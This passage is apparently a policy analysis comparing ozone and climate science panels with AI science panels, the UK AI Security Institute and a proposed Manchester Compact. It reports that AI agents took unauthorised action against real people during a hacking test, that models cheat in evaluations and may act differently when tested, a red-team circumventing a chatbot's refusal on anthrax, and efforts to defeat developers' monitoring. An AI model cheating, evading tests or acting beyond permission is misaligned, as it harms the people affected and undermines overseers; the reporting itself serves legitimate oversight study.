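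The panel more often erred by being too cautious. Its first halon group could not agree on a full phase-out and proposed a 60 per cent cut, yet industrial countries ended halon production by 1994, largely by wasting less and managing existing stocks better. Critics note that large CFC producers profited from HCFCs, which also damage ozone. But if those producers had captured the panel, other fluorine-based chemicals would probably have replaced most of the old ones. Andersen and colleagues estimate that they replaced only about 15 per cent of former uses, with other technologies, better containment and doing without accounting for the rest. Andersen co-chaired the first technology panel, so he has a stake in its reputation.

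Issues in Science and Technology also identifies when the method fails. Firms that think they can block further controls do not send serious people, and firms that expect a judgement to decide whether their own product succeeds hold back what they know. AI developers could easily fall into the second group, because only a few are at the frontier and a finding about one company's training method might decide which of them leads. Firms that use AI models have less to lose from such a finding, but they know much less about how the models work.

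### The methyl bromide exemptions

Before planting strawberries and tomatoes, growers inject methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests. The makers of methyl bromide, unlike the big CFC producers, had no substitute to sell. They joined TEAP's methyl bromide committee in the early 1990s, and together with many growers they fought for a report saying that no alternatives existed. In 1995 most of the committee thought a 50 per cent cut by 2001 was feasible, while other members' estimates ranged from a few per cent to 100 per cent.

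The parties eventually told industrial countries to stop using the chemical by 2005. In 1997 they also agreed to exempt "critical" uses for which growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and the committee had to judge each government's request. By 2003 the committee had more than 200 studies showing excellent results from alternatives. Gareau (2017), who attended the meetings, writes in *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* that the committee recommended rejecting the American request for strawberry fields. The American delegation disputed the assessment, citing studies that forecast high costs, as well as local conditions that it thought the committee had underrated. In November it warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" that supported such treaties at home.

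The parties held a special meeting in March 2004 to settle the matter. Gareau quotes the committee's presenter as recommending that the parties grant the exemptions, and describes this as a reversal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a more confused episode, in which the California Strawberry Commission asked for a change in its proposed exemption and the committee suggested being flexible. The European Community objected, and two days later the committee told delegates that they had misunderstood it and that it had not proposed any change. Both accounts describe the committee bargaining in public over one applicant's tonnage, which probably weakened its authority.

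The committee's co-chair also said that when members could not verify a government's information, they gave the government the "benefit of the doubt". This made requests that were hard to check more likely to succeed, even though governments were supposed to justify their own requests.

The parties approved 13,256 tonnes of methyl bromide for 11 countries in 2005, the year use should have ended. They limited new production for these uses to 30 per cent of each country's 1991 level, and governments that wanted more had to draw on stockpiles. The United States received 7,659 of the roughly 12,150 tonnes of permitted production and imports, or 63 per cent. The tonnages came from the committee's recommendations, but the 30 per cent cap was a compromise between American and European proposals.

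Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, later compared the industry's forecasts with what happened in California. As growers used less of the chemical, their yields, acreage, exports and revenues rose. The forecasts of heavy losses were therefore wrong about the phase-out that took place. But the exemptions made that phase-out gradual, and California strawberry growers kept using some methyl bromide until 2016, so the results do not show that growers would have done equally well if they had stopped in 2005.

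Keeping regulated firms off the committee would not have prevented the dispute. By 2004 the committee's 39 members worked for bodies such as research institutes, regulators, universities, campaign groups and fumigation companies, according to UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), and its list of affiliations has no category for methyl bromide makers. The strongest pressure came from a government acting for its growers, and most of the information about local conditions came from the applicants. The committee had little of the money and staff it needed to check that information itself, and experts from industrial countries usually relied on their employers or governments to pay their travel costs.

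### Disclosure and recusal

After the special meeting, governments argued about which interests should limit a member's participation. In 2004 the United States proposed that members working for interests that an exemption might harm, such as sellers of alternatives, should take no part unless asked. Australia wanted the same restriction for members working for a government that had applied for an exemption, according to UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004). Both proposals were reasonable, and the American one would also have helped the United States, which was the largest applicant.

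The parties adopted TEAP's current rules in 2012, in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. Governments nominate the panel's members and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years, but members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or companies. Current government representatives cannot serve. The panel gives technical information and does not recommend policy.

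UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* contains the rules on conflicts of interest:

- Members disclose their interests every year, and any important change within 30 days. They must list jobs, consultancies, shares and patents, including those of a partner or dependant, and say who pays for their work on the panel.
- A member may withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial secrecy. That member must declare the refusal and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the topic.
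- A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count, and neither do past interests or ones that might arise later.
- If consultation fails to settle a case, three-quarters of the other panel members can exclude a TEAP member from a defined area of work. The member may still answer questions about it.

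An AI panel could benefit most from copying the rule on withheld details. Employees of AI developers will often have secrets they cannot disclose, and this rule would bar them from taking part while they withhold those secrets. The voting rule is weaker because colleagues who have worked together for years may hesitate to exclude one another, and a quarter of the panel plus one vote can block the exclusion of a member who should step aside.

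### Research the CFC makers paid for

The CFC makers also funded science. In 1972, two years before anyone linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont invited other producers to discuss what the gases might do to plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research programme, which spent at least $20 million at universities and government laboratories, according to Andersen and colleagues.

Much of the research the programme paid for went against its sponsors' interests. It supported a network of stations that measured CFCs in the air from 1978. The results indicated that the gases last for decades, long enough to reach the stratosphere, and that the industry could not count on an unknown natural process to remove them first. The programme also helped to fund the 1986 American expedition to Antarctica, whose scientists found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine compounds under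 the ozone hole. This supported the theory that CFCs caused the hole.

During the same years, producers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and parts of the industry worked behind the scenes against federal funding for ozone research. One trade magazine reportedly suggested that the chemists who had raised the alarm were Soviet agents. The industry's public statements were therefore a poor guide to the findings of the research it funded.

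Sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor, but the research funded by the CFC makers did not. The most likely reason is that outside scientists made and published the measurements, and government agencies were measuring the same gases. A company that pays for a drug trial can choose a weak treatment for comparison, whereas the CFC makers had no such control over the atmosphere. Developers who fund AI safety research have more control than the CFC makers did, because they can decide which of their models an outside scientist sees.

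### How the climate panel approves its findings

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of scientists, mostly from universities and research institutes, review published work and write long reports. Experts and governments comment on the drafts over several rounds. The authors then draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line, by consensus. Authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but they cannot keep a sentence that a government will not accept.

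The procedure adds legitimacy, since governments find it awkward to dispute a text they have approved, but some content is lost. In 2014 the draft of one summary included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast each group's emissions were growing. Delegates removed them because some governments feared that the grouping would influence who had to cut emissions under the next agreement. The full report kept the data, but readers were less likely to see them there.

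Issues in Science and Technology blames the climate panel's procedure for its weak advice on how to reduce emissions. Few industry experts take part, and the chapters cover broad themes, whereas TEAP's groups ask whether a particular use could switch to a particular substitute by a given year. The climate panel could hardly cover all of climate change this way, but it could have covered particular industries.

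The IPCC process is also slow. A full cycle takes six to seven years, while TEAP reports every year. Governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, so IPCC reports do not consistently coincide with the reviews, and governments have argued over whether the next set should be ready for the one in 2028. The climate agreements also have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so governments cannot tighten everyone's limits by majority vote, even when a finding is clear.

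### Where the 1.5°C goal came from

Small island states began to demand a warming limit of 1.5°C in the late 2000s, when most governments were discussing 2°C. They drew on research about rising seas and dying coral, but no IPCC report had recommended that limit. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 used 2°C and included a commitment to consider 1.5°C in a later review.

For that review, governments questioned scientists in a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015. The report on the meetings concluded that 2°C was not a safe level of warming and that governments should try to keep well below it, but said the science on 1.5°C was less robust. Researchers had published few scenarios for such a low limit, presumably because few had expected governments to aim for it. In December 2015 the Paris Agreement set a goal of "well below" 2°C and committed governments to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. They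 then asked the IPCC to find out what 1.5°C would involve.

Island states had demanded the 1.5°C goal several years before the review, which gave them a better argument and may have made the goal easier for others to accept. After Paris, the scientific assessment came first. The IPCC reported in October 2018 that, to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In 2021 the Glasgow Climate Pact repeated the 45 per cent cut, the 2010 baseline and the 2030 date, with net zero "around mid-century".

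The matching percentage, baseline and year are strong evidence that the report shaped the text, since negotiators would hardly have arrived at the same three by themselves. The match is weaker evidence of what governments will do, because the pact only "recognizes" that the goal requires these cuts and does not divide them among countries.

Line-by-line approval of a report's summary did not guarantee that governments would support the report. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a sentence that would have "welcomed" the IPCC's 1.5°C report. All four belong to the IPCC, which had approved the summary by consensus two months earlier.

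### Studies of many regimes

Ozone and climate are a poor sample because they are the best-known cases. Political scientists have therefore coded larger numbers of regimes (the agreements and institutions that govern a particular problem) to see which features are associated with success.

Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, compared 14 regimes. They scored each on how much it had changed behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it, and on how close it had come to the best available solution. They rated the ozone regime among the effective ones and the regimes for whaling and trade in endangered species among the ineffective. They also coded how well people understood each problem, and found that poor knowledge did the most harm where governments' interests also conflicted.

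*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares the results of that project with a separate database of 23 regimes, coded by specialists on each regime. It concludes that regimes make a difference, and that knowledge of the problem is one of several factors that help explain how much. The others include the balance of power between governments pushing for action and those resisting it, the rules for making decisions, and how demanding the regime's own rules are. Some of these factors work mainly in combination, so the effect of better knowledge may depend on who holds power.

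There are three reasons to discount these correlations. A specialist who knows that a regime succeeded may remember the science as clearer than it was. Successful regimes also pay for research, so good knowledge can be a result of success as well as a cause. The two projects cover some of the same regimes, including ozone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were separate.

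Ozone and climate fit the general finding that knowledge helps but does not determine the outcome. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the delegates had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions. Scientists now understand climate change far better than they understood ozone loss in 1987, but governments' interests conflict much more over climate, and emissions have risen for most of the time since the first climate treaty.

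Haas and Stevens (2011), in *Organized Science, Usable Knowledge, and Multilateral Environmental Governance*, argue that governments are more likely to learn from a science body when it is insulated from political control and its members are chosen for their expertise rather than their nationality. The study was partly a test of Haas's own theory of epistemic communities. The early ozone panels fit the argument well, because their organisers could choose the participants and publish without political approval.

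It is hard to tell how much that independence contributed, because ozone also involved fewer products and companies, and substitutes arrived quickly. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, notes that some people came to dismiss the Protocol as an easy victory with no lessons for climate policy. The methyl bromide dispute is some evidence against that view of ozone. Advice on CFCs was trusted, but the use of methyl bromide for strawberries led to a public quarrel under the same treaty and much the same rules. This also suggests that independence is easier to keep when the regulated firms have something else to sell.

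## International scientific panels on AI

Two international panels review the science of AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Unlike the ozone panels, neither works under a treaty, so no government has promised to reconsider any limit on AI when the panels report.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Its organisers say more than 100 independent experts write it (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, appeared in 2026.

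Pouget and colleagues found that governments and industry advisers could influence the text of the first International AI Safety Report but not veto it. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, could therefore keep a finding that a government disliked, which is harder under the line-by-line approval used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But a government can also more easily disown a text it never approved.

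### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary every year and can add shorter briefs. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

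The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members. Two Americans sit on the panel as individuals, but an agreement on frontier models would need their government's support. According to the panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025.

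The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, and Russia's delegate reminded the co-chairs of this in June 2026. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The line between military and non-military uses is hard to draw for AI, because companies and armies can both use a model that finds flaws in software. The panel's first report describes that ability, but the panel is not allowed to assess how it would affect the balance between armed forces. A government would very much want that assessment when deciding whether to accept a limit on frontier models.

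The panel is also not allowed to recommend policy. When it launched its report, a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to test models before release. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that such choices belong to governments, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Bengio added that recommendations would politicise the panel's work.

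The rule against recommending policy need not prevent the UN panel from influencing an agreement. The ozone treaty's technology panel does not recommend policy either, yet governments used its answers to practical questions when they set limits. The UN panel has mostly chosen its own subjects so far, but it has offered to take on tasks that governments set. For instance, governments could ask it how much training compute a given capability now requires.

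### What the panel says about evidence

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and, by Ressa's account, wrote their first report in about a month and a half. The *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them.

Much of the problem is that developers control the evidence. They largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Laws require some disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test to a common standard, and concludes that assurance of safety in AI "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers also set their own thresholds for how much risk is too much to release a model, and nobody outside the companies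 verifies them.

Some problems with testing would remain even with better access. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training, and many tests have become too easy to distinguish the best models. The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators can respond by examining a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access.

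Evidence may also arrive too late to act on. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release the technology without waiting for the results. He said governments will sometimes guard against a risk that never appears and sometimes ignore one that does, and suggested that they weigh how much is at stake in each case.

An annual report has the same delay. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow about three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel can publish briefs in between, and could add others to those it has planned. So far, the planned briefs cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but not the testing of frontier models.

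The two panels agree about these problems, but negotiators should not count this as two separate findings, because the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report on both the developers' control of information and the risk of late evidence. The UN panel adds the broad agreement of experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, which may make the warning harder for a government to dismiss as a rival's opinion.

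The panel cannot fill the gaps it describes, because the resolution gives it no power to test a model or demand a developer's data. At the June briefing, Morocco's delegate said that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies creating it. Governments now have a summary that those companies did not write, but much of its information still came from the companies.

### Members' employers and interests

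In a June 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, counted four panel members who work mainly for big American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* supports his count, listing one member each from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which has its own AI models, and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. Several academics on the panel have also founded AI firms.

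Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they may know things about frontier models that their colleagues cannot check. The ozone treaty's technology panel had a similar problem, which it reduced by including companies with opposing interests. Microsoft, Google and Meta compete, so their employees might correct one another's claims about a particular model. They would be less likely to do so when their employers' interests coincide, such as on whether outsiders should have the power to delay a release.

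A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a broader criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that readers cannot judge whether anyone has captured the panel, because the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They do not claim that anyone has captured it. Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

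Under the resolution, candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to disclose them. A United Nations draft from June 2025 only encouraged disclosure, but it expressly covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Negotiators made disclosure compulsory and dropped those adjectives. The final text does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, review them or exclude conflicted members from discussions.

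Other bodies do more than the UN panel to manage conflicts of interest. Each expert on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act must publish a declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them, and members of the ozone treaty's technology panel can vote to exclude a colleague from an area of work. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. The committee would probably do more good, since publishing a conflict does not stop a member from drafting the relevant passage.

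At the June briefing, before the report appeared, the EU delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies (*Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic UN transcript). Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She said that members raised concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. These measures might keep employers and governments out of meetings, but they do not deal with a member who brings an employer's interests into them. The panel does not appear to have replied to the Umeå researchers or published rules on conflicts of interest since then. Oweke notes that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own.

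### Reliance on developers' evidence

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of relying on the kind of evidence it warns about. They say its claims about capabilities rest heavily on material from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for software tasks.

The objection that the panel relies on developers' own documents is partly fair, but in several places it cites them to show what policies the companies have adopted, and they are the obvious source for that. Its main chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models. Some of its evidence comes from users, including a figure that a developer would find hard to fake: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from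 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The critics' stronger objection is that the panel does not explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence. Any review of frontier AI must use some evidence from developers, but the panel could label each important finding as measured by a developer, a paid partner or an unconnected group. Negotiators could then decide how far to discount it.

Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel played down its disagreements. The report describes a broad consensus and adds that members need not endorse every point. Bengio explained in June that each member could refuse to sign off on the final text and have the disagreement recorded at the end, and that nobody did. This rule prevented any one member from blocking the report, but readers cannot see which findings the members argued over. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because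 forty people who must agree tend towards the centre.

The critics suggest publishing meeting summaries and records of deliberations to make disagreements visible. That could discourage members from disagreeing openly if it showed their employers and governments what they had said. The panel could avoid this by publishing the competing positions and the evidence for each without naming who held them.

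### Money, staff and governments

The resolution calls for the UN to support the panel within its existing resources and invites voluntary donations, which donors or the UN must make public. The report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding the panel's in-person meetings. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a common fund, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular piece of work.

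According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI. The office coordinates it anyway. The staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content, which should limit the office's influence over the text.

The panel's findings do not need approval from governments or the UN, but governments can apply pressure in other ways, some of them public. In June, India's delegate said that risks should not become the panel's sole focus and asked for equal attention to AI's benefits for developing countries. China wanted practical recommendations, which the mandate does not allow. More importantly, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in the session that begins in September 2027.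 Members will publish their first full report in 2027 knowing that the governments reading it may soon vote on the panel's future.

### What governments took from the report in Geneva

The panel presented its findings on 6 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme allotted an hour to the report on the first morning, and CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the presentation a central highlight of the day.

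The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards described four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
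- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these commits a state to any specific action. The first is worded similarly to the panel's report, which came five days earlier and argues that the divide between countries is about their capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it. But the co-chairs would probably have written much the same without the report. The resolution had already put gaps in capacity on the Dialogue's agenda in 2025, and developing countries asked for help with them at the June briefing, before they had seen the report.

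The panel's warning about developers testing their own systems is more relevant to an agreement on frontier models, but it is not among the four areas. Delegates had little time to study the report. South Korea had asked in June to receive it before the meeting so that delegations could prepare, and governments received it on 1 July. The Dialogue was also a forum for discussion, with no treaty or declaration under consideration. So far, no commitment by states seems traceable to the report.

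The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the panel. An earlier draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (July 2025), would have had governments negotiate a declaration instead. Even the weaker process should produce a text to compare with the panel's findings. If governments agree, for example, that developers should not be the only ones to test their models, earlier drafts and delegates' statements may show whether the panel persuaded them.

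## State-run AI institutes and the proposed Manchester Compact

Some governments can test frontier models themselves, sometimes before release, which the UN panel cannot do. Britain launched the first institute for this, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers wanted it to influence agreements from the start. In the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, they hoped its evidence would support "technically grounded international governance".

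Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the federal standards agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the leading developers are American, but the Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

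### How the British institute tests a model

The institute first needs access to models, which it gets through voluntary arrangements with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024 the British and American institutes also agreed to share access to models and test some of them together.

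Evaluators then test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. To measure hacking ability, they put the model in a simulated network and record how far it gets through a multi-step attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations.

A "red team" tests safeguards by acting as an attacker. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile in the Indian Express, describes four experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

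Test results depend on choices that an agreement would have to settle. The AI Security Institute found that models score higher when evaluators let them use more computing power during a test. Two honest institutes could therefore disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability because one allowed it more computing power. The AI Security Institute has also found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so evaluators have to check records of what a model did as well as its score.

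Testing AI models can cause harm. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software. An agreement that gave more countries the job of testing frontier models would also need safety rules for the testers.

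After a test, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix any problems. The institute publishes much of its research, but it also works with Britain's national security agencies, and some tests need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Outsiders might learn that a model gives useful advice on biological weapons, but the institute could hardly show them the questions and answers, which might help somebody build such a weapon. A foreign government would have to trust the institute on the most important findings.

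### Access that others can withdraw

In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The British government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

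The American government can cut off access as well. It blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access to their models, and lifted the block in October 2026. It is unclear whether the block explains Anthropic's decision. Either way, the institute's staff and methods were of no use without access to the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that advanced AI development is concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies, and that it is unclear whether Britain will have access to the most important capabilities, or on what terms. An agreement that relied on British testers would therefore need the developers' home governments to promise not to obstruct the testing.

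Evaluators don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would be several months behind the frontier, at least on hacking.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without relying on developers' consent. The Commission can demand access to models, fine developers that refuse, and appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so these powers may not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory. To make use of its right of access, the Commission also needs staff who know how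 to test a frontier model.

Some people want Britain to follow the EU. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the technology executive Stuart Harvey argues that Britain should not need developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The threat would be weaker than the EU's because a developer would lose less by leaving Britain.

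The AI Security Institute has taken the opposite approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not seek to impose requirements and proposes to develop good practice with the industry. Voluntary work can give the institute access that developers might resist giving to a regulator. For example, its staff have tried to defeat the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models. A company might be less willing to allow this if the same people could fine it for what they found. An agreement could combine the two approaches by making basic access compulsory and leaving room for deeper voluntary work.

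### Testing with other governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, when they also completed their first guidance on how to evaluate AI. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

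In a joint exercise in July 2025, members of the network tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose a cybersecurity threat. The main purpose was to improve testing methods, and this may be the network's most useful contribution to an agreement. Governments would more readily accept a limit based on a test that their own experts had helped to develop.

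The British and American institutes have gone further by jointly testing specific models. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Allied institutes can catch each other's mistakes, but they share methods and may share blind spots. A Chinese official could reasonably ask for a Chinese team to repeat the test, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988.

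Most countries have no state-run AI institute. The network has one member in Africa and none in Latin America. If an agreement depended on the network's findings, most governments would have to trust a few richer ones, some of which want their own AI companies to succeed. Governments without an institute would have particular reason to worry if the findings limited which models they could use or build.

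Supporters of the institutes can reply that expertise is easy to share. The British institute gives away its testing software and has published a guide to its engineering methods. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham opened the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. With this help, a government could test the public version of a model and check some of the institute's published claims.

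However, Britain cannot share a developer's unreleased model without the developer's consent, and it is unlikely to share weapons secrets. Countries without an institute might gain more from placing their own experts in British and American testing teams. The two governments' 2024 agreement already provided for staff exchanges. Visiting experts could see how a test worked and tell their governments whether the published account was fair, even if they had to keep the details secret.

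### The letter and the four guardrails

The Manchester Compact is the clearest current example of a proposed international agreement that draws on a state-run body's findings. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He proposed four "guardrails" for AI and asked countries to agree on them during Britain's presidency of the G20. He wants leaders to adopt the compact at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

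The same afternoon, his office published a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, had written to him the day before. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

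The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia summarised their evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a working day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model without people.

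The directors argued that even partial automation is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. But the directors also said progress might slow, because computing power and new training data could run short and AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results by themselves.

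The institute acknowledged that many of its figures came from developers' internal estimates. It has its own evidence that capabilities are rising quickly. ITPro reports that the institute once found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. But an outside test of hacking cannot measure how much of Anthropic's research Claude does, which is central to the warning. On that question, the institute mostly repeated what companies had told it.

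The four guardrails match the letter to different degrees.

| Burnham's guardrail | Related warning in the letter | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and people may be unable to check all the work AI does | Close |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Companies use their best models internally for months before release, so outsiders learn about them late | Close on openness |
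| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits | Very close |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | The central warning concerns loss of oversight, not how to share AI's benefits | Weak |

The first guardrail would be the hardest to turn into a duty. The institute has doubts about current safety techniques, so a government that promised to keep much more capable systems under control would be promising something its own experts may not know how to do. The guardrail could still work as a condition that developers must show how people would control a system before building it, but Burnham has not proposed this.

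The guardrails also leave out the letter's main concern. The directors warned about what could happen "on the current course", in which capabilities advance faster than oversight. None of the four guardrails would slow that advance or set a point at which developers must stop. Even if every country adopted them and experts reported that a developer could no longer control its models, the agreement would not require anyone to act.

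### Which came first, the finding or the policy?

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham announced his G20 plan for a global AI agreement in September, about ten weeks before the directors wrote to him, and named the institute's expertise as a reason why Britain could be an "honest broker". The letter therefore cannot have prompted the plan. In a speech at the UN on 22 September, Burnham also committed Britain to work towards standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI, so openness was already part of British policy.

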